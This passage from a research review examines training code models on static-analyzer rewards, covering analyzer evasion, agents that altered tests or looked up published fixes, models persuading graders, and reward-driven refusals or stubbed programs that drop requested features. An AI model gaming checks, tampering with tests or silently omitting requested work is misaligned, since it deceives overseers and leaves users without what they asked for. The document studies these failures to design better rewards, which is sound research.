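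A model can learn to write vulnerable code that the analyzer misses without any intent to deceive. Suppose a developer asks a model to repair 100 flagged programs, then trains it on the repairs that the analyzer no longer flags. The model repairs 60 programs, leaves 25 in a vulnerable form that the analyzer still flags, and happens to rewrite 15 in a vulnerable form that the rule misses. The developer discards the 25 and trains on the other 75. Filtering improves the training data by lowering the insecure share from 40% to 20%, but the analyzer can't detect any of the insecure examples that remain, and the model learns from them as if they were correct.

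### A test for evasion

To test for evasion, a researcher could train a model on one analyzer's verdicts and have it write programs for the same new tasks before and after training. The training analyzer, a second analyzer and an independent oracle would then judge every program. Here are two invented results for 100 working programs:

| | Before training | After training, with repairs | After training, with evasion |
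|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure and flagged | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Insecure and not flagged | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Secure and flagged | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Secure and not flagged | 36 | 61 | 36 |
| **All flagged** | 34 | 9 | 9 |
| **All insecure** | 60 | 35 | 60 |

The training analyzer can't distinguish these results, since its flags fall from 34 to 9 in both. A drop in its recall doesn't prove evasion either. Recall falls from 50% to 14% even when the model makes real repairs, because most of the remaining weaknesses are ones the analyzer always missed. The clearest sign of evasion is a rise in the number of insecure programs that the analyzer doesn't flag, and counting those requires an oracle.

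Checking with the second analyzer takes less work. If its alerts stay level while the training analyzer's alerts fall, the model has probably learned something specific to the training analyzer. If both fall, the result is less informative, because the two tools may share rules and miss the same vulnerabilities. A control run with random rewards would also be useful.

### Gains that other analyzers confirm

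In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) used a static analyzer, apparently the one that Bhatt and colleagues built at Meta, to choose pairs of programs for training. They gave a model tasks designed to elicit particular weaknesses, told it what the analyzer had found in its code, and kept its repairs if the analyzer raised no further alert. They then trained the model to prefer the repaired version to the flagged one.

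After training, the share of programs with an alert fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. In a smaller comparison, training Phi-3-mini removed about as many alerts as letting the untrained model revise each program up to five times. But the same analyzer seems to have been used to choose the training pairs and score the results. A model can clear many alerts without making its programs more secure, as Lunghi and colleagues found with prompting.

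*PurpCode* provides an outside check on this method and introduces its own. PurpCode won the defenders' side of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a university competition. It trains a model in two stages, first on worked examples that cite security rules and then through reinforcement learning with GRPO. In the second stage, code earns no reward if Amazon's CodeGuru analyzer reports a problem of at least medium severity.

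The table shows the percentage of secure answers from one base model, Qwen2.5-14B, after each kind of training. The CWEval score also requires the program to work.

| Benchmark | Main judge | Base model | ProSec | PurpCode, first stage | PurpCode, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9 | 75.5 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Attacks from the competition | CodeGuru | 47.9 | 58.0 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
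| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Tests | 48.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

PurpCode was trained without rewards from CodeQL, yet its largest gain is on the benchmark scored with CodeQL. That would be surprising if the model had only learned to write weaknesses in forms that CodeGuru misses. The ProSec results are also encouraging, since they show an improvement under both CodeGuru and CodeQL, and neither was used to choose the training pairs.

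The tests are much less informative. All four CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 tasks. PurpCode would then have gained one task, in the first stage, and ProSec two. Reinforcement learning on CodeGuru's verdicts did not raise the tested score, but with so few tasks a real gain of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

A near-perfect CodeQL score by itself isn't good evidence of security. SafeCoder, an older method that trains on fixes that programmers committed to GitHub, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec with the same base model. But its CWEval score fell from 48% to 20%, and it answered only 26% of the harmless requests in one test of excessive refusal. PurpCode answered 98% of those requests, so general refusal doesn't explain its CodeQL score.

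CodeQL is also poor at distinguishing secure programs from insecure ones. On CWEval solutions by three GPT-5 models, Le and colleagues measured its recall at 34% and its false-positive rate at 18%, for a J of 0.16. PurpCode's training wasn't entirely independent of CodeQL either, because the developers had used it alongside CodeGuru to identify weaknesses in the code behind the training tasks.

PurpCode reports that its model exploited the analyzer. With a reward of 0 or 1, the model learned that an answer without code never raises an alert. This shows that a model can find an unintended way to satisfy a security analyzer, but it isn't evasion as defined above, because an answer without code contains no vulnerability.

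### Gains that tests don't confirm

ProSec does worse in a comparison by Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They tested three smaller models before and after ProSec training. The benchmarks were CyberSecEval, scored with its own checker, and CWEval, scored with its tests in five languages.

Wu and colleagues report a score that counts each secure program in proportion to how well it works. The columns marked with an asterisk are calculated by dividing that score by the average functionality, which gives roughly the secure share of the working code.

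| Model | Secure by CyberSecEval's checker | Same, working code* | Secure by CWEval's tests | Same, working code* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5% → 77.0% | 58% → 69% | 23.5% → 16.0% | 45% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4% → 71.7% | 58% → 63% | 32.8% → 14.6% | 51% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% → 69.3% | 59% → 63% | 33.6% → 27.4% | 55% → 51% |

The trained models wrote much more code that didn't work, which can make the unadjusted results look like evasion. In those results, the kind of analyzer that chose the training pairs reports safer code from every model, while the tests report less secure code. Broken code can contribute to both changes, because an analyzer may find nothing to flag in it and it usually fails CWEval's security tests. Before training, the programs that CWEval classified as secure passed 81% to 98% of their functional tests on average, depending on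 the model, and the others passed 31% to 43%.

The adjustment removes much of the contrast. Among working code, the checker's score rises by about 12, 5 and 4 percentage points for the three models, while the tests' score changes by about +5, −3 and −3. The remaining gap of seven or eight points for each model could be chance, because CWEval has only 119 tasks and all three models attempted the same ones.

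A model can also show such a gap without training on this checker's verdicts. SafeCoder learned from GitHub repairs instead, and the same calculation gives it a gap of 15 to 19 points. The benchmarks may be responsible. Bhatt and colleagues built CyberSecEval's tasks around patterns that their analyzer recognises, so a model could learn to avoid those patterns properly and still be no better at avoiding the weaknesses that CWEval tests.

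Wu and colleagues were promoting a competing training method, so they had an interest in the comparison's outcome. A more serious problem, which *PurpCode* shares, is that the analyzers and the tests mostly judged programs written for different tasks. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the number of insecure, unflagged programs rose. Running Meta's analyzer on the trained models' CWEval solutions would be a simple way to find out.

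Le and colleagues come closer to the proposed test. They used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with several rewards, including REAL, which is based on static analysis. Half of each reward came from unit tests and half from the security signal. They measured how often the models' programs passed both functional and security tests that were not used in training.

With REAL, the 3B model's training reward kept rising while its score on the independent tests eventually fell, finishing at 38.8%. The same model scored 49.3% when the security half of the reward came from the attack-based FALCON. The 7B model scored 57.1% with REAL and 68.7% with FALCON, and the late decline was less clear. Le and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with overoptimization, in which a model keeps improving on the reward while getting worse at the real task.

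This is the best evidence that training on a static-analysis reward can go wrong, but it doesn't show that models learned to evade the rules. The reward could have risen because more programs passed the unit tests, because fewer raised alerts, or both. The independent score could have fallen because the programs became less secure or because they stopped working. Training the 3B model with a reward from a neural network led to an even lower final score, 29.5%, so the problem isn't specific to static analysis. Separate curves for alerts, functionality and security would help identify the cause.

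*SecureCodeRL* (2026) also uses an analyzer in its reward, lowering the score of programs that pass their tests but trigger serious Bandit findings. But it uses competitive-programming problems, in which a program reads input and prints an answer. Most such programs don't need a database, a web request or a shell command, so they give a model little opportunity to learn secure habits or to evade Bandit's rules.

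### How coding models exploit tests and judges

Evidence that models exploit their rewards is much stronger for rewards other than analyzer verdicts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the team that develops the Qwen models, describes using reinforcement learning to train agents to repair software. An agent receives a description of a problem in a real project, edits the code, and earns a reward if the project's tests pass. Some agents looked up the published fix or altered the tests instead of solving the problem.

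The Qwen team trained one model with the test reward alone and another with a monitor that penalised suspicious shortcuts. The figures are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of code repairs. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Tests pass, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Tests pass | 68.8% | 61.1% |

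The unmonitored model scores almost eight percentage points higher when judged only by the tests, but 20 points lower when solutions with a detected shortcut count as failures. During its training, the test score could stay high while the share of legitimate solutions fell sharply.

The improvement with the monitor may be smaller than it looks. The Qwen team used the same monitor to penalize the model during training and to classify solutions as legitimate, so the model may have learned some shortcuts that the monitor misses. The team tried to limit this by having an automated reviewer look for new shortcuts and add them to the monitor during training, but they don't report an independent human count of the shortcuts that remained.

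Other work suggests that automated reviewers miss many exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well models detect exploits in 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, about half of which contained one. GPT-5.2 did best, with an average F1 of 0.63 when it could compare several sessions and 0.45 when it saw each one alone.

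Attempts at shortcuts don't always succeed. In an earlier analysis by the Qwen team, agents passed the tests in 60% of all sessions, but in only 41% of those where they tampered with the evaluation software and 72% of those where they retrieved an existing solution. Agents may tamper mostly when they are already stuck, so the tampering may not have caused the lower pass rate. Retrieving solutions is the bigger concern for training because it came with above-average rewards.

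The same paper has an example closer to static analysis. The Qwen team used language models to judge web pages, and some of these judges read the source code and looked at screenshots without operating the page. Models trained on their scores wrote longer and longer code, which raised the scores. Training with a judge that received recordings of clicks, scrolling and typing in a real browser led to better pages, and the code stayed about the same length.

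### Would models exploit an analyzer in the same way?

A program can satisfy a static analyzer without doing what the analyzer's designers wanted, and this is the main feature that makes these exploits possible. The particular exploits may not work against analyzers.

The repair agents could search for solutions and change files. A model that only writes a program, which software then passes to an analyzer, has fewer ways to evade the rules. An agent that can edit the whole project may also be able to change the analyzer's settings.

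A language model grading code may favor a longer program, but a fixed rule gives no credit for length, and extra code gives the rule more places to match, as in Mahmud and colleagues' C++ study. An analyzer's reward therefore probably encourages short programs more than padded ones.

A model may also gain less from evading an analyzer than from cheating on a bug-fixing task. Fixing a bug in a large project is difficult, so looking up the answer saves a lot of work. Passing a name to a database as a query parameter is no harder than pasting it into the query, and a model that can already write the secure version can earn the reward by doing so. Analyzers often raise no alert on the hardest security problems, such as deciding who may see a record, so the model has nothing to evade.

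Models should be most likely to learn evasion where a rule flags code that is hard to replace, like the `eval` call in the calculator. There, the model may write a proper repair too rarely for training to reinforce it, while an insecure version that the rule misses gets the full reward. This is a prediction from how the training works, and none of the studies above tested it.

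## Do models trained on analyzer verdicts write timid, feature-poor code?

They can. Models trained only to avoid alerts have produced empty programs, and in one experiment two small models lost more than 40% of their working programs. The measured losses are much smaller when the reward also includes functional tests, but models can still drop features that the tests don't cover.

### How doing less clears alerts

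Every query, file operation or system command in a program might match one of an analyzer's rules, so a program that does less tends to raise fewer alerts, and an empty function raises none.

Suppose a video site needs a function that saves an upload and makes a preview image with ffmpeg, a separate program:

```python
def save_video(upload, folder):
    path = folder / f"{uuid4()}.mp4"
    upload.save(path)
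    subprocess.run(["ffmpeg", "-i", path, "-frames:v", "1", path.with_suffix(".jpg")])
    return path.name
```

The function chooses the filename itself and doesn't use a shell, so a visitor can't inject a command. An analyzer with a broad rule may still flag both the import of `subprocess` and the call to it. A model could clear those two alerts in several ways without improving the code:

| Response | What the model writes | Which tests would fail? |
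|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No code | All of them |
| Stub | A function that returns a name but saves nothing | Any test that looks for the file |
| Dropped feature | A function that saves the video but makes no preview | Only a test of the preview |
| Avoided construct | A function that makes the preview with a Python library | None, if the preview is right |

Avoiding the construct may lose no functionality, or the library may handle fewer video formats than ffmpeg does. Prompted models have already shown a related problem, overcompliance, by removing a network address that the task required. Training could turn such a reaction to one alert into a habit that persists when no analyzer is running.

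Rewards can also encourage refusals directly. In *PurpCode*'s secure-coding tasks, secure code gets a reward of 1 and flagged code gets 0. A refusal without code gets 0.8, because models should refuse malicious requests. If fewer than 80% of the programs a model would write for a harmless task are secure, it gets a higher reward on average by refusing. PurpCode nevertheless rarely refused harmless requests, perhaps because its training also rewarded useful answers.

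### When the reduced program earns more

Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed minus a penalty *p* for each alert. The video function has ten tests, two of which check the preview. The full version passes all ten and raises two alerts, so it earns 1 − 2*p*. The version without previews passes eight and raises none, so it earns 0.8, which is the higher reward when *p* is greater than 0.1.

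More generally, dropping a feature pays when

penalty per alert > share of tests lost ÷ number of alerts avoided

If no test covers the preview, the reduced version fails no additional tests, so the threshold is zero. Any penalty, however small, favours dropping the preview.

| Version | Tests passed | Alerts | Reward if *p* = 0.05 | Reward if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with `subprocess` | 10 of 10 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
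| No preview, two tests check it | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No preview, no test checks it | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Preview made with a library | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that training need not make the model timid. If the model sometimes writes a complete version that triggers no alerts, and the tests cover the preview, that version gets the highest reward. Without those tests, it gets no more reward than the version that drops the preview, which is easier to write.

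Some published rewards are harsher than this example. REAL, the static-analysis reward that Le and colleagues later tested, averages the share of tests passed and an analyzer score, which is 1 for a clean program and 0 for a flagged one. A flagged program that passes every test earns 0.5, the same as a clean program that runs but fails every test. A clean program that passes one test in ten earns 0.55.

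Le and colleagues saw a similar danger in false alarms. Their own checker treats a program as secure when the result is uncertain, because repeatedly penalising correct code would push the model toward "over-defensive" solutions that do less. They give this as their reason for the design but did not measure the effect.

### Training with and without the test reward

The best evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced REAL. In its early experiments, a model rewarded only for code in which the analyzer found no problem learned to write empty programs or just comments.

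They later trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with the test reward alone, the analyzer reward alone, and both together. The table shows the results on 164 security-related Python tasks held out of training. "Works" means a program passes all its functional tests, and "clean" means the analyzer used for training finds nothing.

| Reward | 0.5B: works | 0.5B: clean | 3B: works | 3B: clean | 7B: works | 7B: clean |
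|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.8% | 36.0% | 28.0% | 33.5% | 29.9% | 39.0% |
| Tests only | 73.2% | 14.0% | 76.8% | 28.0% | 78.0% | 34.8% |
| Analyzer only | 7.3% | 92.7% | 15.9% | 90.2% | 34.1% | 83.5% |
| Both | 58.5% | 79.9% | 73.8% | 84.8% | 75.6% | 82.9% |

With the analyzer reward alone, the number of working programs fell from 21 to 12 for the 0.5B model and from 46 to 26 for the 3B model, but rose from 49 to 56 for the 7B model. Perhaps the 7B model could already write clean, complete programs often enough for training to reinforce them. The reward's penalty for code that wouldn't run may also have helped.

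A second set of 85 database tasks shows the same pattern with smaller losses. Analyzer-only training reduced the number of working programs by five, four and one for the three models, in order of size, and every program they wrote was clean. In a third experiment, the analyzer checked for maintainability problems such as missing type annotations. The share of working programs fell from 19.7% to 4.4% for the 0.5B model, but only from 59.0% to 56.5% for the 7B model.

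The analyzer's effect on functionality, when tests are also in the reward, is best measured against tests-only training, because the tests account for the combined reward's large improvement over no training. With the analyzer added to the test reward, the 0.5B model wrote 24 fewer working programs, the 3B model five fewer and the 7B model four fewer. On the database tasks, each model wrote one fewer.

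Those losses are small for the two larger models, given that REAL gives a higher reward to a clean program that passes one test than to a flagged program that passes them all. Apparently the models usually found a version that was clean and functional. Yao and colleagues give an example from the 0.5B model, which had to write a database search by room type and price. Its first query pasted in the user's input and joined two conditions with AND where the task required OR. During training it switched to query parameters but kept the AND, which it corrected later.

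Another comparison suggests the analyzer may have discouraged some legitimate code. Yao and colleagues trained the 7B model to imitate the secure reference solutions. That model solved 142 of the 164 security tasks, compared with 124 for the model trained with REAL, but only 51% of its programs were clean. Either it imitated the solutions badly or the analyzer flags a lot of secure code. Yao and colleagues built the analyzer to catch as many vulnerabilities as possible and accepted some loss of precision, which makes false alarms more likely.

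Pass rates don't distinguish programs that leave out a tested feature from programs with ordinary mistakes, so the losses are an upper limit on the number of tasks that failed because of timidity. The models could also have left out untested features without lowering their pass rates.

### A pilot in which every program was clean

*SecureCodeRL* combines a functionality score, weighted at 60%, with a score based on Bandit's findings, weighted at 40%. It gives partial credit for functionality to help a weak model learn. A program that runs and prints something earns 0.6 of the functionality score even if every test fails.

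This can give a useless program a higher reward than a correct one. A clean program that prints only wrong answers earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4, or 0.76. A program that passes every test but has the worst possible Bandit score earns 0.6.

The pilot can't show whether models respond to that incentive. It tested four versions of a 1.3B DeepSeek model on 20 prompts each, and Bandit flagged none of the 80 programs. The most successful version wrote valid Python for 12 prompts, and one of those programs passed at least one test.

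Much of this clean code was broken. Another version wrote valid Python for only three of its 20 prompts and still got a security score of 100%. *SecureCodeRL* also compares three larger models without this training, and the model with the cleanest code wrote working programs least often. StarCoder2-7B had no security findings in 99.7% of its programs, but only about 20% were valid Python and about 1% passed all their tests. DeepSeek-6.7B had the most findings, yet about 83% of its programs were valid and 14% passed. CodeLlama-7B came between the two on all three measures. With only three models, this pattern could be chance, but an analyzer usually reports nothing about a program it can't parse.

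### Working code lost to other security methods

Dai, Xu and Tao's *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), the final version of their earlier study, contains the largest joint measurement of security and functionality. It compares four methods that don't use an analyzer's verdict as a reward: the training methods SVEN and SafeCoder, the prompting method PromSec, and CodeGuard+, which changes how the model chooses each word without changing its weights.

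They tested the methods on 1,140 general Python tasks, each with about six functional tests. They counted a program as clean only if CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer all found nothing. They left out the two language-model judges, which had flagged nearly every program in the manual check.

The table below gives Dai and colleagues' figures for the share of working, clean programs that stopped working but stayed clean after a method was applied.

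| Method | CodeLlama-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Mistral-7B | StarCoder-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN (training) | 69% | 34% | 59% | 72% | 68% |
| SafeCoder (training) | 73% | 21% | 28% | 84% | 53% |
| CodeGuard+ (word choice) | 34% | 17% | 40% | 9% | 58% |
| PromSec (prompting) | 56% | 77% | 70% | 62% | Not tested |

These programs had no alerts to clear, so breaking them brought no improvement that the analyzers could measure. But counting only programs that already worked exaggerates the damage, because it leaves out failing programs that the method may have repaired. With SafeCoder, for example, Qwen2.5-Coder lost 21% of its clean, working programs, yet the share of all its programs that were clean and working hardly changed (p = 0.74).

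Some of the percentages also come from very few programs. Dai and colleagues highlight that CodeGuard+ made 80% of the StarCoder programs that had worked but been flagged clean but non-functional. The published percentages are consistent with just five such programs, four of which broke.

Dai and colleagues read DeepSeek-Coder's failures to find out how programs broke. Before any method was applied, the model had written about 146 programs that worked but were flagged. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

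| Method | Became clean and stopped working | Of these, lost the flagged code |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 |

In 143 of the 183 cases (78%), the model left out the code that caused the alert. Others contained junk, such as the word "task" repeated over and over, or ignored the instructions. Eight still had a vulnerability that all three analyzers missed.

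In one case, the task was to write a function that creates a number of text files in a given directory, each containing a random digit. DeepSeek-Coder's original program did this and passed every test, but with CodeGuard+, only the imports and the function's declaration remained. Dai and colleagues consider the original vulnerable because it didn't check the directory's name, but the function was supposed to write wherever the caller chooses, so the deleted code may not have been a vulnerability.

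This is good evidence that secure-coding methods can produce stubs, and that the problem can't be detected from security scores alone. It is weaker evidence about training on analyzer verdicts, because SVEN and SafeCoder train on examples instead, and the models are small and old. Wu and colleagues found that earlier training methods lowered a combined score for security and functionality by 14% to 54%. One of those methods, ProSec, does use an analyzer to choose its training examples.

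### When less code is safer

Writing less code can also be the right response to an alert. *SecureCodeRL* gives an example of a shortcut that a model should lose:

```python
formula = "a + b"
out = eval(formula)  # flagged
out = a + b          # same result, no alert
```

Removing the `eval` call removes no useful feature. Dai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the task was to copy a spreadsheet. The original program did this securely, but with CodeGuard+ the model wrote `os.system(f'cp {original_location} {new_location}')`, which lets anyone who controls a filename run commands. A model that had learned to avoid shell commands would have written a safer program with the same features.

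Dropping a feature can also improve security. The video function is safe from command injection, but ffmpeg still has to process a file from a stranger, and a bug in ffmpeg could let a malicious video do harm. A site without previews doesn't have that risk. Leaving previews out is sensible if nobody asked for them, but if the site's owner did, the model has made the program safer by failing to do what was asked, and it should at least report the omission.

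Losing working programs also matters less if they were insecure. When Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to GPT-4o, the share of programs that worked fell from 60.4% to 46.2%, but the share that worked and had no analyzer flags fell only from 37.7% to 35.6%. About 85% of the net loss was therefore in flagged programs. If the flags were right, many developers would accept that trade. But most of the flags probably came from Bearer, which raised more false alarms than the other two analyzers in the study's manual check.

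### Telling prudence from timidity

A combined score can't settle which of the two has happened. Dai and colleagues propose one called SAFE, which gives a flagged program zero and a clean program a score that rises with the share of tests it passes:

SAFE = (e^(share of tests passed) − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

SAFE would give the full video function zero because of its two alerts, even if both are false alarms. The timid version, without previews, would score 0.71, so it would rank first, as it would under a reward with a large penalty. Dai and colleagues also use a stricter measure that counts only clean programs that pass every test, and both versions would score zero on it.

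Reporting functionality and security separately is more informative, provided that an independent oracle judges security. A model that has learned prudence should write fewer insecure programs but about as many working ones. The control should be a model trained on the same tests without the analyzer in its reward, because otherwise gains from the tests can hide the loss of features caused by the analyzer.

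The tests also need to cover every feature the task requests, and some tests need to be kept out of training. Program length and the share of harmless requests the model refuses are easier to measure, but they are only warning signs. A shorter program may have lost a requested feature or just an unnecessary `eval`.

The most direct check would use two groups of tasks involving a construct that analyzers often flag, such as `subprocess`. In the first group, an ordinary library function could do the same work more safely. In the second, the code would need to call an outside program and could do so safely. A prudent model would stop using `subprocess` only in the first group, while a timid one would avoid it in both and fail the second group's tests.

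## Which remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Most remedies remove false alarms but can't find vulnerabilities that the analyzers missed. Running tests and exploits can find them, and this remedy also has the best results from training on code. However, exploits take work to write, and they miss some vulnerabilities too. The last two columns below refer to the studies described in this section.

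| Remedy | Error it reduces | Main cost | Evidence from model-written code? | Evidence from training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting among analyzers | False alarms | More missed vulnerabilities | Yes | No |
| A model reviews each alert | False alarms | Loses some correct alerts | No | No |
| Forwarding only selected rules | False alarms, broken programs | No alerts from the dropped rules | Indirect | No |
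| Running tests and exploits | False alarms and misses | Writing and running the exploits | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting the reward for known error rates | Neither (it rescales the reward) | Measuring the error rates | No | Yes, on mathematics |

### Voting among analyzers

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, used a vote among static analyzers to count vulnerabilities in patches for 21,294 GitHub issues from SWE-bench. Llama 3.3 70B received each issue and the files the developers had changed, and rewrote those files. The researchers ran Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL on the files before and after each patch and kept only the new findings. A finding passed the vote if at least two of the three tools reported something new in the same file. One researcher then read the remaining findings and discarded the false ones.

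They did the same for the developers' own patches and, on a subset of 2,294 issues, for patches by coding agents. The agents included OpenHands and SWE-agent, which let a model edit a project and run commands.

| Patches by | New findings | Passed the vote | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,440 | 185 | 135 (73%) |
| Developers, same issues | 1,398 | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| OpenHands | about 1,383 | 195 | 44 (23%) |
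| SWE-agent | 1,057 | 54 | 4 (7%) |

Before the vote, Llama's patches and the developers' patches look about equally risky. Afterward, Llama's patches have 11 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the developers'. The developers' total of 1,398 is doubtful, because the counts for the three tools add up to only 1,105, but the 11-fold difference after the vote doesn't depend on it.

The vote worked much less well on the agents' patches. Of the 195 OpenHands findings that passed, 122 were in test files, scripts for reproducing the bug, or packages and tool files that the agent had left in the project. Of the other 73, 44 (60%) were real. Excluding such files before the scan would have removed most of the false alarms with little downside.

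Nobody checked the 1,255 Llama findings that failed the vote, so the number of real vulnerabilities among them is unknown. An earlier draft of the study, *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, acknowledges that the vote favors precision over recall and may miss some true positives.

The vote is also more likely to confirm weaknesses for which two tools have a rule. The most common types among Llama's confirmed vulnerabilities were command injection, `eval` injection and unsafe deserialization. These are largely the patterns for which Semgrep and Bandit share rules, according to Lunghi and colleagues. The elevenfold difference therefore applies to a few well-known mistakes, and the comparison between the two groups might come out differently for missing permission checks.

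Voting helps most when the tools make independent errors. Suppose three analyzers err independently and each flags 20% of secure programs. A majority vote will flag only about 10% of those programs. If each analyzer has a recall of 60%, the vote raises it to 65%, but if each has a recall of 30%, the vote lowers it to 22%. If none of the tools can detect a missing permission check, recall for that flaw is zero at any voting threshold.

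Real tools often make the same errors. Requiring Semgrep and Bandit to agree would have removed none of the flags on DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs, and requiring CodeQL and Semgrep to agree hardly changed J on GPT-4o's programs. Requiring agreement is still useful for a researcher who has to check findings by hand and can't read 1,440 of them. Basing a reward on agreement would be riskier, because real vulnerabilities that only one tool flags would no longer be penalized.

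### Asking a model to review each alert

A reviewer that understands the code can dismiss an alert that a rule gets wrong. Here is a Python version of a Java program on which both CodeQL and Semgrep raised false alarms:

```python
values = {"a": "fixed text", "b": param}
os.system("echo " + values["a"])
```

The visitor's text, `param`, goes into one dictionary entry, but the command uses the other. The analyzers treated everything read from the dictionary as tainted because tainted data had gone into it.

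Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested how well models filter such alerts. Their main dataset, the OWASP Benchmark, contains 2,740 small Java web programs, 1,415 of them vulnerable. They ran four analyzers and gave the alerts to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 or DeepSeek Chat. Each model worked either alone or inside an agent that could open other files.

At least one analyzer flagged 98.3% of the secure programs. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, the best combination, reduced that to 6.3%. It often succeeded by looking beyond the flagged file. For example, one program appeared to use a weak encryption mode, but that mode was only a fallback, and the agent found a safe one in the configuration file.

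The same reviewer dismissed 314 (22%) of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it assessed. Even so, the review raised J on this benchmark to about 0.7. The four analyzers together had a J close to zero because they flagged almost everything, and CodeQL alone had a J of 0.29. All three values are calculated from the published rates.

The losses were very uneven:

| Weakness | Vulnerable programs dismissed |
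|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the secure setting | 50.0% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The reviewer was reliable when it could trace data from a source to a sink. It often dismissed weak algorithms as poor practice rather than vulnerabilities, though human reviewers also disagree about this. A developer who used the reviewer as a filter in a reward would stop penalising most weak hashing.

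Xiong and Zhang also sampled 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects and 50 from C and C++ projects. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and a few runs didn't finish.

| Alerts from | Reviewer | False alarms dismissed | Correct alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java projects | GPT-5 with OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Java projects | Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
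| Java projects | DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| C and C++ projects | Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |
| C and C++ projects | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 8 of 22 | 1 of 28 |

GPT-5 dismissed the largest share of false alarms on the Java projects, 93%, but also two-thirds of the correct alerts. The C and C++ result is the most impressive, and the vulnerable code was fixed after Claude's training data ended, but some of those alerts only concerned unused variables. All of these figures are rough because each sample had only 50 alerts.

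None of this code was model-written, so the results may not carry over to code that is. Judge models did badly on model-written code in the studies by Dai and colleagues and by Le and colleagues.

The best reviewer cost about 15 cents per program, so training on 10,000 tasks with eight programs each would cost about $12,000 per pass if every program needed a review. The cheapest agent combination cost 0.3 cents per program and left 13% of the secure programs flagged. On this benchmark, Xiong and Zhang measured how many vulnerable programs were no longer flagged after review only for the best reviewer.

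Training also rewards a model for finding arguments that persuade the reviewer. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which judges such as GPT-4o accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. A reassuring code comment might have the same effect. The reviewer also receives only flagged programs, so it can't catch vulnerabilities that the analyzers miss. On SecEvalPlus, where the analyzers flag about 5% of insecure programs, even a perfect reviewer would leave recall at about 5%.

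### Selecting which rules to forward

Lunghi and colleagues experimented with Steering, the method that interrupts a model when Semgrep raises an alert. Based on the results, they recommend that developers forward only alerts from rules with a local, unambiguous fix, and filter out alerts that conflict with the task. They also recommend letting the model contest an alert, so that it must either fix the code or justify the flagged behaviour by pointing to the specification.

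Of the three remedies, they tested only a weaker version of the second, an instruction to ignore conflicting recommendations. It almost always failed to protect the required network address.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of what selection might achieve. A case is one program paired with one rule that interrupted it. Each cell gives the number of cases in which Steering made an insecure program secure, then the number in which it broke a working program.

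| Rules counted | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 that interrupted a model | 64 / 32 | 15 / 51 | 1 / 24 |
| All except the network-address rule | 64 / 14 | 15 / 38 | 1 / 17 |
| Only XML, `eval` and `pickle` | 58 / 4 | 14 / 35 | 1 / 12 |
| Only XML | 30 / 2 | 9 / 6 | 0 / 2 |

The network-address rule never led to a repair here, so dropping it loses none. For DeepSeek, keeping just three rules preserves 58 of the 64 repairs and avoids 28 of the 32 breakages. For Qwen2.5-72B, the same three rules would still cause more breakages than repairs, so the best choice of rules also depends on the model.

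This estimate is optimistic because it uses rules selected after the results were known. It also assumes that each rule acts alone, although one program can trigger several. A proper test would choose the rules on one set of tasks and measure their effect on another. The closest existing experiment is SecReason, whose rules were calibrated to two models' mistakes.

Alerts that conflict with the task specification are easy to filter out when the specification names the flagged address. Filtering is harder when the conflict depends on interpretation, as when a task asks for a calculator and never mentions `eval`. A person or another model then has to read the task and decide whether the flagged behaviour is necessary.

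Letting the model contest alerts means that the model that wrote the code decides whether an alert is valid. This could work well in a prompt, where a developer can read the model's reasons. In training, an automatic grader would have to judge those reasons, and the model could earn the reward by defending its code more persuasively instead of improving it.

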